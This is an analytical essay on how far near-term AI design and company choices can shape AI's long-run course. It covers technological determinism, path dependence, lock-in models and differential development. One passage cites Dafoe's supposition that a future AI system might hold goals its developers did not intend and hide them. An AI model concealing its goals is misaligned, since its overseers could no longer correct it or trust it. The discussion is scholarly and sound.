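# Technological Weather and Technological Climate: How Far Near-Term Design and Company Conduct Can Steer AI

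## The distinction and how to test it

Technological weather is how people currently use a technology, how today's systems are designed, and how the companies that build them behave. Technological climate is the direction the technology takes over decades. Nicklas Berild Lundblad, a researcher who has built policy teams at Google, Stripe and the AI laboratory DeepMind, applied this distinction to artificial intelligence in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States. He argued that people can influence the weather, but that this doesn't mean they can choose the climate.

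Whether he is right matters because legislators, campaigners and AI companies put much of their effort into weather: how a chatbot treats teenagers, when a company releases a product, which uses a contract forbids. If the effects of such choices disappear within a few years, the choices may still be worth making for the people they protect now, but they will not determine what AI is like in 2045. If some of the choices have lasting effects, it is important to know which ones.

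### Lundblad's argument

CEPA gives no date for the essay, but it was probably written in autumn 2025. Lundblad mentions the muted reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and a question on the prediction market Manifold about an "AI winter" at the end of that year. An AI winter is a period in which investors lose faith and research funding dries up. Talk of one was common at the time. Fortune (2025) described on 1 October how earlier winters began when promising advances failed to deliver, most often because academics exposed the limits of a technique and real-world adoption failed, though sometimes for only one of these reasons.

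Manifold's traders put the chance at 1.1%, and Lundblad agreed with them. He argued that a disappointing product is no more evidence that AI will leave society unchanged than a cold summer day is evidence that the planet is cooling. He seems right about that so far. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) recounted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

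So far "weather" means the mood of the market. Later in the essay Lundblad gives the word its second and more interesting sense, the one that covers uses, design and company behaviour. The difference is easy to miss. Nobody decides the mood of the market, but somebody does decide how a chatbot works. With the second sense in place, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have more influence over technological weather than over ordinary weather.
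2. Influence over technological weather does not automatically bring influence over the technological climate.
3. When a technology becomes a "geopolitical hinge", any single political constituency will find it hard to affect its long-term path.
4. AI has become such a hinge.
5. So policymakers should prepare for a range of futures.

Step 2 is a point of logic and hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, which the essay develops little. Lundblad does not define a hinge. The term most naturally means a technology that governments believe their relative power depends on, so that none of them will hold back while its rivals carry on. The China newsletter Sinocism, in *Xi’s India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI*, ascribes something like that attitude to political leaders in both Washington and Beijing. But Lundblad assumes step 4 and does not argue for it. In step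 3, he claims only that changing the path is "not impossible, but hard" for a *single* constituency, and he leaves open what several could do together.

This makes him a poor fit for technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He expects to be called a determinist and partly accepts the label. He replies that technology and the earth's climate may both be complex systems that grow out of collective choices over decades and centuries.

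His practical proposal is a long-term observatory for AI to explore scenarios, the main dimensions of change and the policy options. He takes the format from climate researchers, who describe a world one degree warmer, then two, then three. He suggests replacing degrees with the percentage of jobs AI displaces, the length of the tasks AI can do on its own, and the percentage of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) that change over time. One scenario might describe a country where AI has displaced 5% of jobs, and the next a country where it has displaced 15%.

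Lundblad then writes that once governments have picked the measures, they can set ambitions for the pace of change and try to keep the share of displaced jobs below a certain level by a certain date. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because a limit on the pace of AI over many years is a choice about the climate, and he doubts anyone can choose the climate.

Two readings would make him consistent. He may mean limits that many governments set together, since the hinge argument only concerns governments acting alone, but the rivalry that made AI a hinge also stands in the way of such an agreement. Or the limits may apply only to AI's effects, as when a country slows layoffs through labour law while AI itself improves at full speed elsewhere. The second reading is easier to defend, but it concedes that the limits won't change the technology's course. People also dispute whether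 limits on pace are desirable at all. In October 2026, CEPA's own journal published *AI: Let's Not Pause Progress*, on the risks and lost benefits of pacing or banning AI development.

His advice on regulation contains a similar tension. He writes that lawmakers should take the long view and avoid legislating for shifts in the weather, yet he also says people have the most influence over the weather. His advice is sound only if weather never turns into climate.

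### What the analogy carries over

Atmospheric science treats weather and climate as two kinds of prediction problem. A weather forecast starts from measurements of the current atmosphere. Errors in those measurements grow as the forecast runs forward, and at around two weeks the forecast has lost all correlation with reality, according to the University of Toronto's *Climate Basics*. Climate prediction does not have this limit because the long-run pattern depends on conditions that act on the system the whole time, such as sunlight and the concentration of greenhouse gases, rather than on the starting point. Climate scientists call these influences forcings. For example, anyone can predict that January in Toronto will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast rain there for a particular day next January.

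The mathematician Edward Lorenz showed the first half of this with a simple system of three equations. Two paths that start from almost identical points soon diverge, but over a long run both visit the same regions about equally often, so a small change in the starting point alters the system's weather. A lasting change to one of the constants in the equations alters its climate, because it shifts how often paths visit each region.

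Which of the two dominates depends on how far ahead one looks. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, fluctuations inside the climate system may outweigh the effect of greenhouse gases in the near term, but forcing should dominate over the longer term. Different emission scenarios lead to clearly different global temperatures only after a few decades. Even in the atmosphere the boundary is gradual, since a forecast for the coming season draws on both the present state of the oceans and slower outside influences.

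In AI, the starting conditions are things like a product launch, a design decision or a change of chief executive. The forcings are pressures that persist whoever is in charge, such as the falling cost of computation, commercial demand and military rivalry. If AI behaves like the atmosphere, a company's choice changes which products appear and when, but not the long-run direction. This is the useful part of the analogy, because it separates how long an act lasts from how far its effects reach. A government can sign a law in an afternoon that changes the pressures on an industry for a generation, while a company can keep a policy for ten years without changing anything outside the company.

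But the earth's climate is a bad example of something people do not affect. Models reproduce the observed warming only when they include human activity, according to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI FAQ Chapter 03*. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) plots the rise in global temperature against all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1850, and the relationship is close to a straight line, so every tonne adds to the warming, whoever emits it. People made the resulting climate without anyone choosing it. It is hard for one actor to choose the climate at one moment, which fits the modest version of Lundblad's claim exactly. The comparison does not support the stronger claim that the long-run direction of a technology lies beyond human influence.

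A deeper mismatch is that weather does not change the sun's output, whereas technological weather can change the forcing, because investment, demand and law come from people reacting to last year's products. Economists and historians call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on early events, even small ones. Forecasting a path-dependent technology requires knowing its starting point, which a climate forecaster can ignore. Lundblad's doubt and a more hopeful view therefore differ mainly over whether AI is path-dependent, and in which respects.

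The degree-style scenarios are also less useful for AI than for climate. Because warming tracks total emissions so closely, a government can turn a temperature limit into a budget of tonnes. Nobody has a curve linking the amount of computation companies use to build AI systems to the percentage of jobs those systems displace, so a regulator can't work out what to restrict from a ceiling on lost jobs. Temperature is also a single number, whereas Lundblad's three measures could easily diverge.

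### Five parts of a trajectory

"The direction of AI" covers several things that people might influence to different degrees, and separating them requires some terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the program on data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI system has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is one whose parameters the company keeps, letting customers use the model only through its own service.

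AI's trajectory, its path over time, then has five parts. One is timing, or how soon a capability arrives. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was trying to change the timing when he asked the whole industry to slow down in September 2026. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

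Order means which capabilities come first. For example, software that finds and repairs security holes might arrive a few months before or after software that exploits them at scale, and that gap could matter more than how early or late both arrive.

Form is the kind of system developers build. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, while GPT-5 answers questions on almost any subject. An AI industry made up mostly of specialised tools like AlphaFold would be very different from the present one, even at the same level of technical skill.

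Control means who can run the systems and who can switch them off. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched a strong model, Kimi K3, and planned to release its weights, while the best American models stayed closed. *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, noted that Moonshot itself admitted K3 was not at the frontier, and judged that releasing weights at that level carried few risks. It also predicted that Chinese companies would stop releasing the weights of their best models once those models became dangerous, probably within six months, because Beijing would then have much the same incentives as Washington. If that is right, pressures common to both countries determine who controls the systems more than any company's philosophy does.

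Use is what people do with the systems once they have them. The same language model can coach a pupil through algebra or help a fraudster write persuasive letters in twenty languages.

The boundary between weather and climate may fall in a different place for each of the five. A rival can cancel a delay by catching up, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, although a better model may make those copies irrelevant. People might therefore be unable to steer the timing of AI but still able to steer who controls it. Lundblad's measures mostly track how fast AI advances and how severely it affects the labour market, so a country could stay under his ceiling for lost jobs and still end up with two companies controlling every capable system.

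### The surviving share

To steer AI, in the sense that matters here, is to make a difference to its trajectory that is still there after rivals have responded and later systems have replaced today's. A little arithmetic helps to keep this straight. Suppose a choice makes a difference of size *d* today, and a share *s* of that difference survives each time a new generation of systems replaces the old one. After *n* generations, what remains is

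*d* × *s*^*n*

The surviving share *s* is a measure devised for this report. Nobody has estimated it for AI as a whole, and the formula is not meant to describe how AI develops.

Suppose a company's restraint delays a capability by twelve months. If *s* is 0.5, the next generation arrives six months late, the one after that three months late, and the fifth later generation about eleven days late, which is roughly 3% of the original delay. If *s* is 1, every later generation also arrives twelve months late. If *s* is above 1, the delay grows, and at 1.2 it reaches about thirty months after five generations. A growing difference is easier to picture in form than in timing. An early design attracts users, the users attract programmers who build tools for it, and the tools make the next version of that design more attractive than its competitors. This growth has a limit, because a design's share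 of the market can't exceed 100%.

| Surviving share *s* | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | about 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 249% | 38 times the original, if nothing stops the growth |

Persistence matters more here than initial size. When half of a difference disappears with each generation, doubling the original effort extends its influence by only one generation. Compare a large intervention that fades quickly (*d* = 100, *s* = 0.5) with a smaller one that fades slowly (*d* = 10, *s* = 0.9). By the fourth generation the smaller one is slightly ahead, and by the fifth it has nearly twice the effect. Lundblad's climate unfolds over decades. If a new generation of AI arrives about once a year, twenty years is twenty generations, and even a choice that keeps 90% of its effect each time will have lost most of it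 by then.

Path dependence means that *s* stays at or above 1 for some early events. Lock-in is a state in which no single actor is willing to bear the cost of leaving the current path. If thousands of firms had written their software around one type of model, each might prefer another type but find it too expensive to switch alone. Lock-in keeps *s* close to 1 for whatever choice came before it, good or bad, and pushes *s* towards 0 for later attempts to change course.

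The formula could mislead because it treats the share as constant. A single generation built on different principles could wipe out a difference that had survived the previous ten.

Measuring *s* is harder than defining it, because *d* compares the actual world with one in which nobody made the choice. Climate scientists can approximate that other world by running their models with and without human emissions. People who study AI have no such simulator and only one history to study, in which many companies and governments act at once. They have to use substitutes, the oldest of which is argument about how technology and society shape each other.

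## Arguments for and against technological determinism

### The older debate

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) examined this claim by asking whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and whether a given technology brings a particular kind of society with it.

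Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies, at least those of production, develop in a set order. A society must master electricity before it can get to nuclear power. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead, as shown by the absence of electrical experiments in 1500. He added that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained the order by arguing that an invention has to wait for the knowledge behind it, and then for the skills and supplying industries that turn a single machine into a usable technology. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, for example, had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder.

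Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he admitted how easy it is to look back at any sequence and call it necessary. Simultaneous invention is probably his best evidence, but it shows only that individual inventors are replaceable. If two people apply to patent the same device in the same week, the device would have been invented without one of them. It might not have appeared if a law had stopped them both, or if nobody had paid for research in that field. Many proposals for steering AI likewise use laws, money and agreements to affect a large number of developers at once.

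Even when some inventions depend on others, they can still arrive in many different orders. Suppose that tools for attacking computers take three inventions, each building on the last, and that tools for defending computers take another three. If neither chain depends on the other, the six inventions can arrive in 20 different orders, ranging from all the defensive inventions first to all the offensive ones first.

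Heilbroner was more cautious about the kind of society a technology brings. Factories needed workers who kept to a timetable and managers who coordinated them, whoever owned the factories. But the Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries and a different political system. He settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He thought the computer would give us technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge. Of the five parts of a trajectory, he treated order as mostly fixed and control as open.

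He also thought that determinism described a period of history in which markets and science had unleashed technical change, while the public means of guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, people's influence over technology depends partly on the institutions they build, and determinism could become less true.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further, arguing that people do choose, but under so much pressure that they always choose the most efficient technique. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined such ideas in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. He also raised the possibility that technology might follow neither human plans nor any law of development, leaving people to drift among unintended consequences.

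A later generation of sociologists and historians, the constructivists, rejected determinism. They argued that the form a technology takes results from the choices, interests and conflicts of particular people. They studied how engineers, firms and users had argued over early designs, and found abandoned designs and rival visions where determinists had seen a single path of development. Even the shape of the bicycle was unsettled at first. But showing that people disagreed about a design doesn't prove that the losing design could have lasted. A historian can learn from the minutes of a meeting what a firm's managers wanted, but not what would have happened to the firm if they had decided differently.

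Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position, which he called technological momentum. He argued that people can easily shape a young system. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff and customers who have arranged their lives around it, and from then on society does more of the adapting. On this view, determinism can be false of a new technology but become fairly accurate over several decades.

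### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and published a paper from it in 2015. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, though the paper predates that job. By then "determinism" had become mainly a word that critics used to dismiss other people's work. Dafoe thought this was a loss, because the critics had lumped several different claims together. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he went through the main ones:

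- Technological politics: people build their political aims into things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that cavalry could use to reach a riot.
- Technological momentum: sunk costs keep a large system going in the same direction, as Hughes described.
- Unintended consequences: each new technology knocks society one way or another, as in Winner's image of drifting at sea.
- Long-run trends: some patterns continue for decades whoever is in charge, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

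Technological politics, momentum and long-run trends have very different implications for AI. If technological politics is right, a designer's decision can shape other people's behaviour for a long time, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by determinism. If momentum is right, people who act early have more influence. Only the long-run trends suggest that individual choices cancel out.

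Dafoe also found that researchers who study technology close up, through interviews and archives, tend to conclude that individual decisions matter, while those who study whole economies or centuries of warfare tend towards determinism. Some constructivists took this to mean that the large-scale scholars had not looked closely enough at the facts. Dafoe disagreed, and compared the large-scale scholars to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. Scientists who study only wind and thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss that observation just because nobody can yet explain how the moon moves water.

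Both camps could be right if only a share *s* of the difference a decision makes survives each generation of technology. A researcher who studies a decision in the month people make it sees the whole difference *d*. A researcher who looks back after many generations, *n*, sees *d* × *s*^*n*, which for most decisions is close to zero. The camps may also disagree partly because they measure different things. A study of transport speeds over 300 years, for example, would not distinguish one bicycle design from another. It could miss choices about form and control because it didn't measure them, even if their effects never faded.

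Whatever the explanation for the pattern, the long-run trends need a cause. Dafoe proposed one that he called military–economic adaptationism. It has five steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group (a firm, a state or a whole civilisation) is free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military strength.
3. That group uses its advantage to win customers, capital or territory.
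4. The other groups adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to those that have.
5. Eventually nearly everyone who still has resources uses it, whatever they thought of it at the start.

Historians arguing against determinism had said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that competition then forces people through it. In his main example, Japan's rulers gave up firearms for about two centuries, until foreign warships put an end to that choice.

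The mechanism doesn't require constant war, because leaders who can foresee defeat will adopt a technology in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing planes. This makes the theory more realistic but, as Dafoe concedes, harder to test. When a government modernises in peacetime, a historian can attribute the decision to fear of rivals or to an ideology of national greatness, and the documents may fit both explanations.

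In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. Since most countries get most of their technology from abroad, this argument bears more on how fast inventions spread than on what gets invented.

Dafoe's mechanism supplies the reasoning that Lundblad's "geopolitical hinge" lacked. But competitive pressure applies only to choices that would put a company at a disadvantage. If two designs perform equally well and one is easier to inspect, a company can choose that one without losing ground to its rivals. The pressure also varies in strength. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined in the modern era, though he adds that fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

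### The argument that AI's future is already written

Three founders of Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating the whole economy, have published a much stronger version of determinism. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is roughly this:

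1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon makes the next.
2. Societies can do without a technology if a substitute is nearly as good and as cheap, or if its advantages would take many decades to arrive.
3. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else can provide, societies may delay or regulate it, but they can't forgo it.
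4. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such advantages, and AI that only assists workers won't be able to compete with it.
5. Therefore people will build AI that replaces workers entirely, whatever anyone chooses now.

The essay makes exceptions for substitutes and slow benefits to account for nuclear power, which the United States largely stopped expanding, and human cloning. To support the claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible, it cites simultaneous discoveries and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish society. In an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

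Dafoe made a similar point to 80,000 Hours. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce errors, long before computation was cheap enough for the method to have much impact. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was bound to discover how useful it was. So there is a window in which a breakthrough is likely, and a single laboratory can only change the date within that window. An actor large enough to change the price of computation might move the window.

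Barnett and colleagues support their claim about replacing workers with the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The example shows that full automation scales better wherever human time is the bottleneck. Some customers may still want a person, and some laws may require one, but Barnett and colleagues reply that a country that declines to adopt AI would fall behind the rest. This reply depends on much the same competition as Dafoe's argument.

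The larger problem is that the essay opens with a bolder claim than the one it defends. It begins by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, regardless of what it chooses. After discussing nuclear power and cloning, it claims only that people can't permanently forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages. That weaker claim is compatible with a delay of twenty years, with defensive tools arriving before offensive ones, and with either five companies or five billion people owning the machines. Someone could accept every premise and still think people can influence when technologies arrive, in what order and form, who controls them and how they are used.

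Even if full automation is inevitable, that alone gives no one a reason to hurry. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that it would be good, mainly because it would bring abundance and medical cures, and that people should therefore accelerate it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so it is partly a recruitment advert. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but engineers with qualms are easier to hire if they believe that refusing would make no difference. Dotson (2015), who studies the politics of technology, examined how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and he treated that belief as an obstacle to democratic control. If enough engineers and voters believe a technology is unavoidable, their belief could help make it so.

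### Could the argument be proved wrong?

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answered the essay point by point on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, an organisation that supports philosophically minded technologists. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest of his own. He recommends AI models that each serve one person as one alternative to full automation, and he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such models.

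He points out that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim halfway through, from technologies in general to those with a decisive advantage. He argues that nothing could refute the narrower claim, because they infer whether a technology had a decisive advantage from whether people developed it despite resistance, which is the history they are trying to explain. Any technology that people left undeveloped would then count as lacking a decisive advantage, rather than as a counterexample.

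Barnett and colleagues could answer that they judge a technology's advantage separately from whether countries adopt it. They say that cloning would take decades or even centuries to yield its benefits, presumably because clones have to grow up and enter the workforce first. Readers can check that reasoning without knowing whether any country has allowed cloning. Similarly, nuclear power produces the same electricity as coal, and did so before any government restricted it.

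They could also state the test in advance. For example, they could predict that if a technology would raise a country's output by a tenth within ten years, and no alternative could do so for less than twice the cost, at least one country will adopt it within thirty years of its becoming feasible. The numbers are invented, but a single technology that met the conditions and went unused for thirty years would refute a claim of this form. The essay contains no such thresholds, so Drago's objection is fair to the argument as it stands, though it doesn't show that the argument can't be repaired.

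The prediction about AI is also weak because it has no date. If people still do most of the work in 2100, a defender can say that full automation is on its way. Drago anticipates this reply and objects to it on the same grounds. Policy decisions made now depend heavily on whether "inevitable" means within ten years or within two hundred.

Drago's discussion of renewable energy is a stronger objection. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and governments and investors supported solar and wind power until both could compete. Barnett and colleagues treat the absence of a substitute as a fact about a technology, but people can create substitutes, and whether they have one in 2045 may depend on what they fund in 2026. Barnett and colleagues could reply that solar panels only had to match coal, since a unit of electricity is the same whatever produced it, while tools that assist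 workers would have to match machines that need no workers. That seems harder, and how much harder is an empirical question that neither side has answered.

Drago also cites the AI industry as proof that people can change the course of technology. Google published the research behind the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, by Drago's account, most people there doubted it would succeed. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, and he notes that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But forecasts also shrink when earlier ones were wrong. And if computing power was the real constraint, another laboratory might have done much the same a few years later. Even if Drago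 is right, his example shows people speeding AI up, which is what Mechanize wants them to do.

His remark that people who believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't bother to work for it is even weaker. People may still want to do the work themselves, as a builder may want the contract for a bridge he is certain will be built.

Drago wants AI that helps people do their jobs, and he thinks it could win out over AI that replaces them if it starts early enough. Products tend to become cheaper and better as companies sell more of them. Individuals who want help with their work outnumber enterprises that want to replace staff, so the makers of assistive tools might get feedback and improve faster. But once automation has taken enough of those individuals' jobs, they can no longer pay for the tools, and the opportunity is gone. This is an argument from path dependence, and Drago admits he can't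 guarantee that it will work. He supports it partly by pointing to the poor quality of autonomous agents in 2025, a reason that becomes weaker as the agents improve.

### Differential technological development

Drago's proposal is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily stopping them. The idea should appeal to people who accept a good deal of determinism, because even if a dangerous capability is coming anyway, they can still try to have the protection ready first.

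Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours the example of seatbelts. People could have seen the value of restraining a passenger in a collision without having a combustion engine, so in principle they could have invented seatbelts before cars and fitted them from the start, but drivers waited decades for them. He also mentioned vaccines developed before a disease spreads, and clean energy that might have become cheap early enough to displace fossil fuels.

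He thinks the idea is important but has serious doubts about how often it can work. Anyone who wants to redirect a technology this way has to know that two paths are viable and which one leads to the better outcome.

Identifying even one viable path is hard. Anyone who knows what will work next in technology can build a very good business on that knowledge, so other people are looking for it too. Steering technology is harder still, because it requires finding a second path that others aren't already following but that would succeed with some extra effort.

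Choosing between the paths is even harder, because each leads to further technologies with their own side effects. Winner, for example, argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central control and tight security, while wind and solar power allow more local control. Even if he was right about the politics, someone choosing between these energy sources decades ago would also have had to weigh accidents, air pollution and the climate.

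Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that AI safety is an easier case. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Nobody is campaigning for misaligned AI, so the only question is how much alignment research to do, and more is fairly clearly better. Dafoe agreed that it was a good investment, but replied that the market might have funded much of it anyway, because customers want assistants that follow their instructions.

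Dafoe's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers who were worried about the dangers of advanced AI developed the technique. Dafoe suggested that without any investment motivated by safety, it might have arrived perhaps two years later, when commercial demand led other researchers to solve the problem.

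The figure is a guess made in conversation, and nobody has estimated it properly. If it is about right, the safety researchers made the technique available two years earlier, but it was coming anyway. Wiblin also raised the possibility that the technique sped up AI in general, since it made chatbots useful and profitable. Differential development depends on the gap between protection and danger, which doesn't change if both arrive two years sooner.

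Dafoe works for a company that sells AI, and the view that customers would have demanded safe products anyway is convenient for such a company. But he still sees a use for outside effort, which he would direct to problems the market won't solve in time. For example, a future system might have goals its developers didn't intend and hide them. Selling today's products may give companies little reason to solve that problem, and it could first become serious when a mistake would do the most harm.

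A two-year head start can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all. Introducing seatbelts two years earlier would have saved two years' worth of crash victims, whatever happened afterwards. A temporary lead could change the long-run direction of AI only if it coincided with an event that nobody could later undo.

### Acting early and making it last

David Collingridge described the timing problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma combines Hughes's point about momentum with Dafoe's point about prediction. An early choice may have a high surviving share, but nobody can be sure that the difference it makes is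 a good one. Waiting improves the chance of choosing well but makes the choice less likely to last.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct once people learn more. A licensing rule meets that standard, unlike the release of a model's weights. The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the wish to steer technology, because a policy that legislators can easily reverse is usually one that their opponents can reverse too. A legislator who follows Collingridge is better protected against her own mistakes, but her policy is less likely to last.

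William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the effects of some choices could last far longer than Collingridge had in mind. His *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to people who say that the effects of any action eventually fade. In the notation used earlier, they believe that *s* is below 1 for everything people do. Many of them make an exception for human extinction, since nobody would be left to reverse it, and conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should work on preventing extinction rather than on improving the future if humanity survives.

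MacAskill argues that extinction isn't the only exception. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several developments he considers fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive that could make early choices extremely persistent. These include a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Human institutions drift because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AGI system could in principle keep an exact copy of its original instructions and apply them indefinitely.

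His argument in the paper, which is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* collection, has two parts, greater control over the future and less disruption. Those in power would become better at getting the outcome they want, and fewer shocks would remove them. For example, suppose that defending a star system is much easier than attacking one. Whoever owned it at the beginning could then keep it for as long as they liked. They might sell it or give it away, but the initial division would still strongly influence every later one, as MacAskill writes in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum version of the summary.

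One reader of the same post on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that a single culture couldn't hold together across several star systems because messages can't travel faster than light. This is a good objection to the idea of one lasting interstellar culture, but a weaker one to the claim about ownership, since settlers who drift apart culturally can still keep what they have.

MacAskill argues that these developments could come soon enough to matter for AI policy, because an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could bring many of them in quick succession. He puts the chance of one starting within ten years at more than one in three. That number is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't very confident that the developments will occur. He also has a professional stake in the conclusion, because Forethought's research programme depends on there being lasting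 choices to find.

Even if he is right, most technological weather isn't on his list. The date of a product launch or the way a chatbot treats teenagers doesn't obviously determine who holds power after an intelligence explosion, but the values that companies train into their models might do so if those models later help to design their successors or run institutions. *Better Futures* lists aligning AI values, governing superintelligence and governing space among the ways to steer the long-run trajectory. It also recommends making some commitments explicitly temporary, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

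MacAskill expects early choices to last, while Dafoe expects competition to erase them. These views seem to contradict each other, but Dafoe's mechanism works only while rivals can take resources from a group that chooses badly. If one power defeats all the others, or if defence becomes so easy that nobody can take anything from anyone, that pressure stops and the arrangements in place at the time could persist. Mechanize's argument has the same limit, because it relies on nations falling behind if they refuse to automate. So early choices might have little lasting effect while AI developers and states compete on roughly equal terms, but a very large effect if that competition ends.

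## Models of when an early push lasts

MacAskill and Dafoe reach different conclusions about early choices because they assume different conditions. Economists have built models in which such conditions are exact, so we can work out when an early push lasts and when it wears off. These models show which facts about AI would matter, but they can't prove that AI meets their conditions.

### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

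The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had worked out most of it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each chooses A or B and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

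Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. One reason is that engineers learn from machines in use and build better ones. Another is compatibility, which the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* illustrates with railways. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use it.

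Suppose each buyer values her favourite 2 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Writing *a* and *b* for the number of people who have already adopted A and B, the payoffs are:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 2 + 0.1*a* | 0.1*b* |
| Prefers B | 0.1*a* | 2 + 0.1*b* |

Someone who prefers B will still buy A if 0.1*a* is greater than 2 + 0.1*b*, which happens once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. Likewise, someone who prefers A will buy B once B is more than 20 ahead. The threshold is the strength of the preference divided by the bonus per adopter, here 2/0.1. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, and we assume, to keep the numbers round, that buyers then choose the leader. Once a product leads by 20, the market is locked in, because every later buyer chooses the leader and adds to its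 lead.

Before that, everyone buys her own favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that A eventually takes the market when it is *x* adopters ahead. The next buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down, so

*P*(*x*) = ½*P*(*x* + 1) + ½*P*(*x* − 1)

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that *P* follows a straight line. It is 0 when A is 20 behind and 1 when A is 20 ahead, so

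*P*(*x*) = (*x* + 20)/40

From an even start, A wins with probability 20/40, or one half, and the contest lasts for 400 buyers on average. If a government persuades ten people to adopt A before anyone else arrives, A's chance rises to (10 + 20)/40, or 75%. Those ten purchases change the final result in a quarter of cases, even if the market later grows to ten million buyers.

### Without increasing returns, the head start fades

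If popularity adds nothing to a technology's value, every buyer always chooses her favourite. A's head start of ten stays the same on average, but it matters less as the market grows. A's expected share is 50.5% after 1,000 buyers and 50.05% after 10,000. By then, chance differences in who arrives will typically have moved the lead by about 100 in either direction, far more than the original ten.

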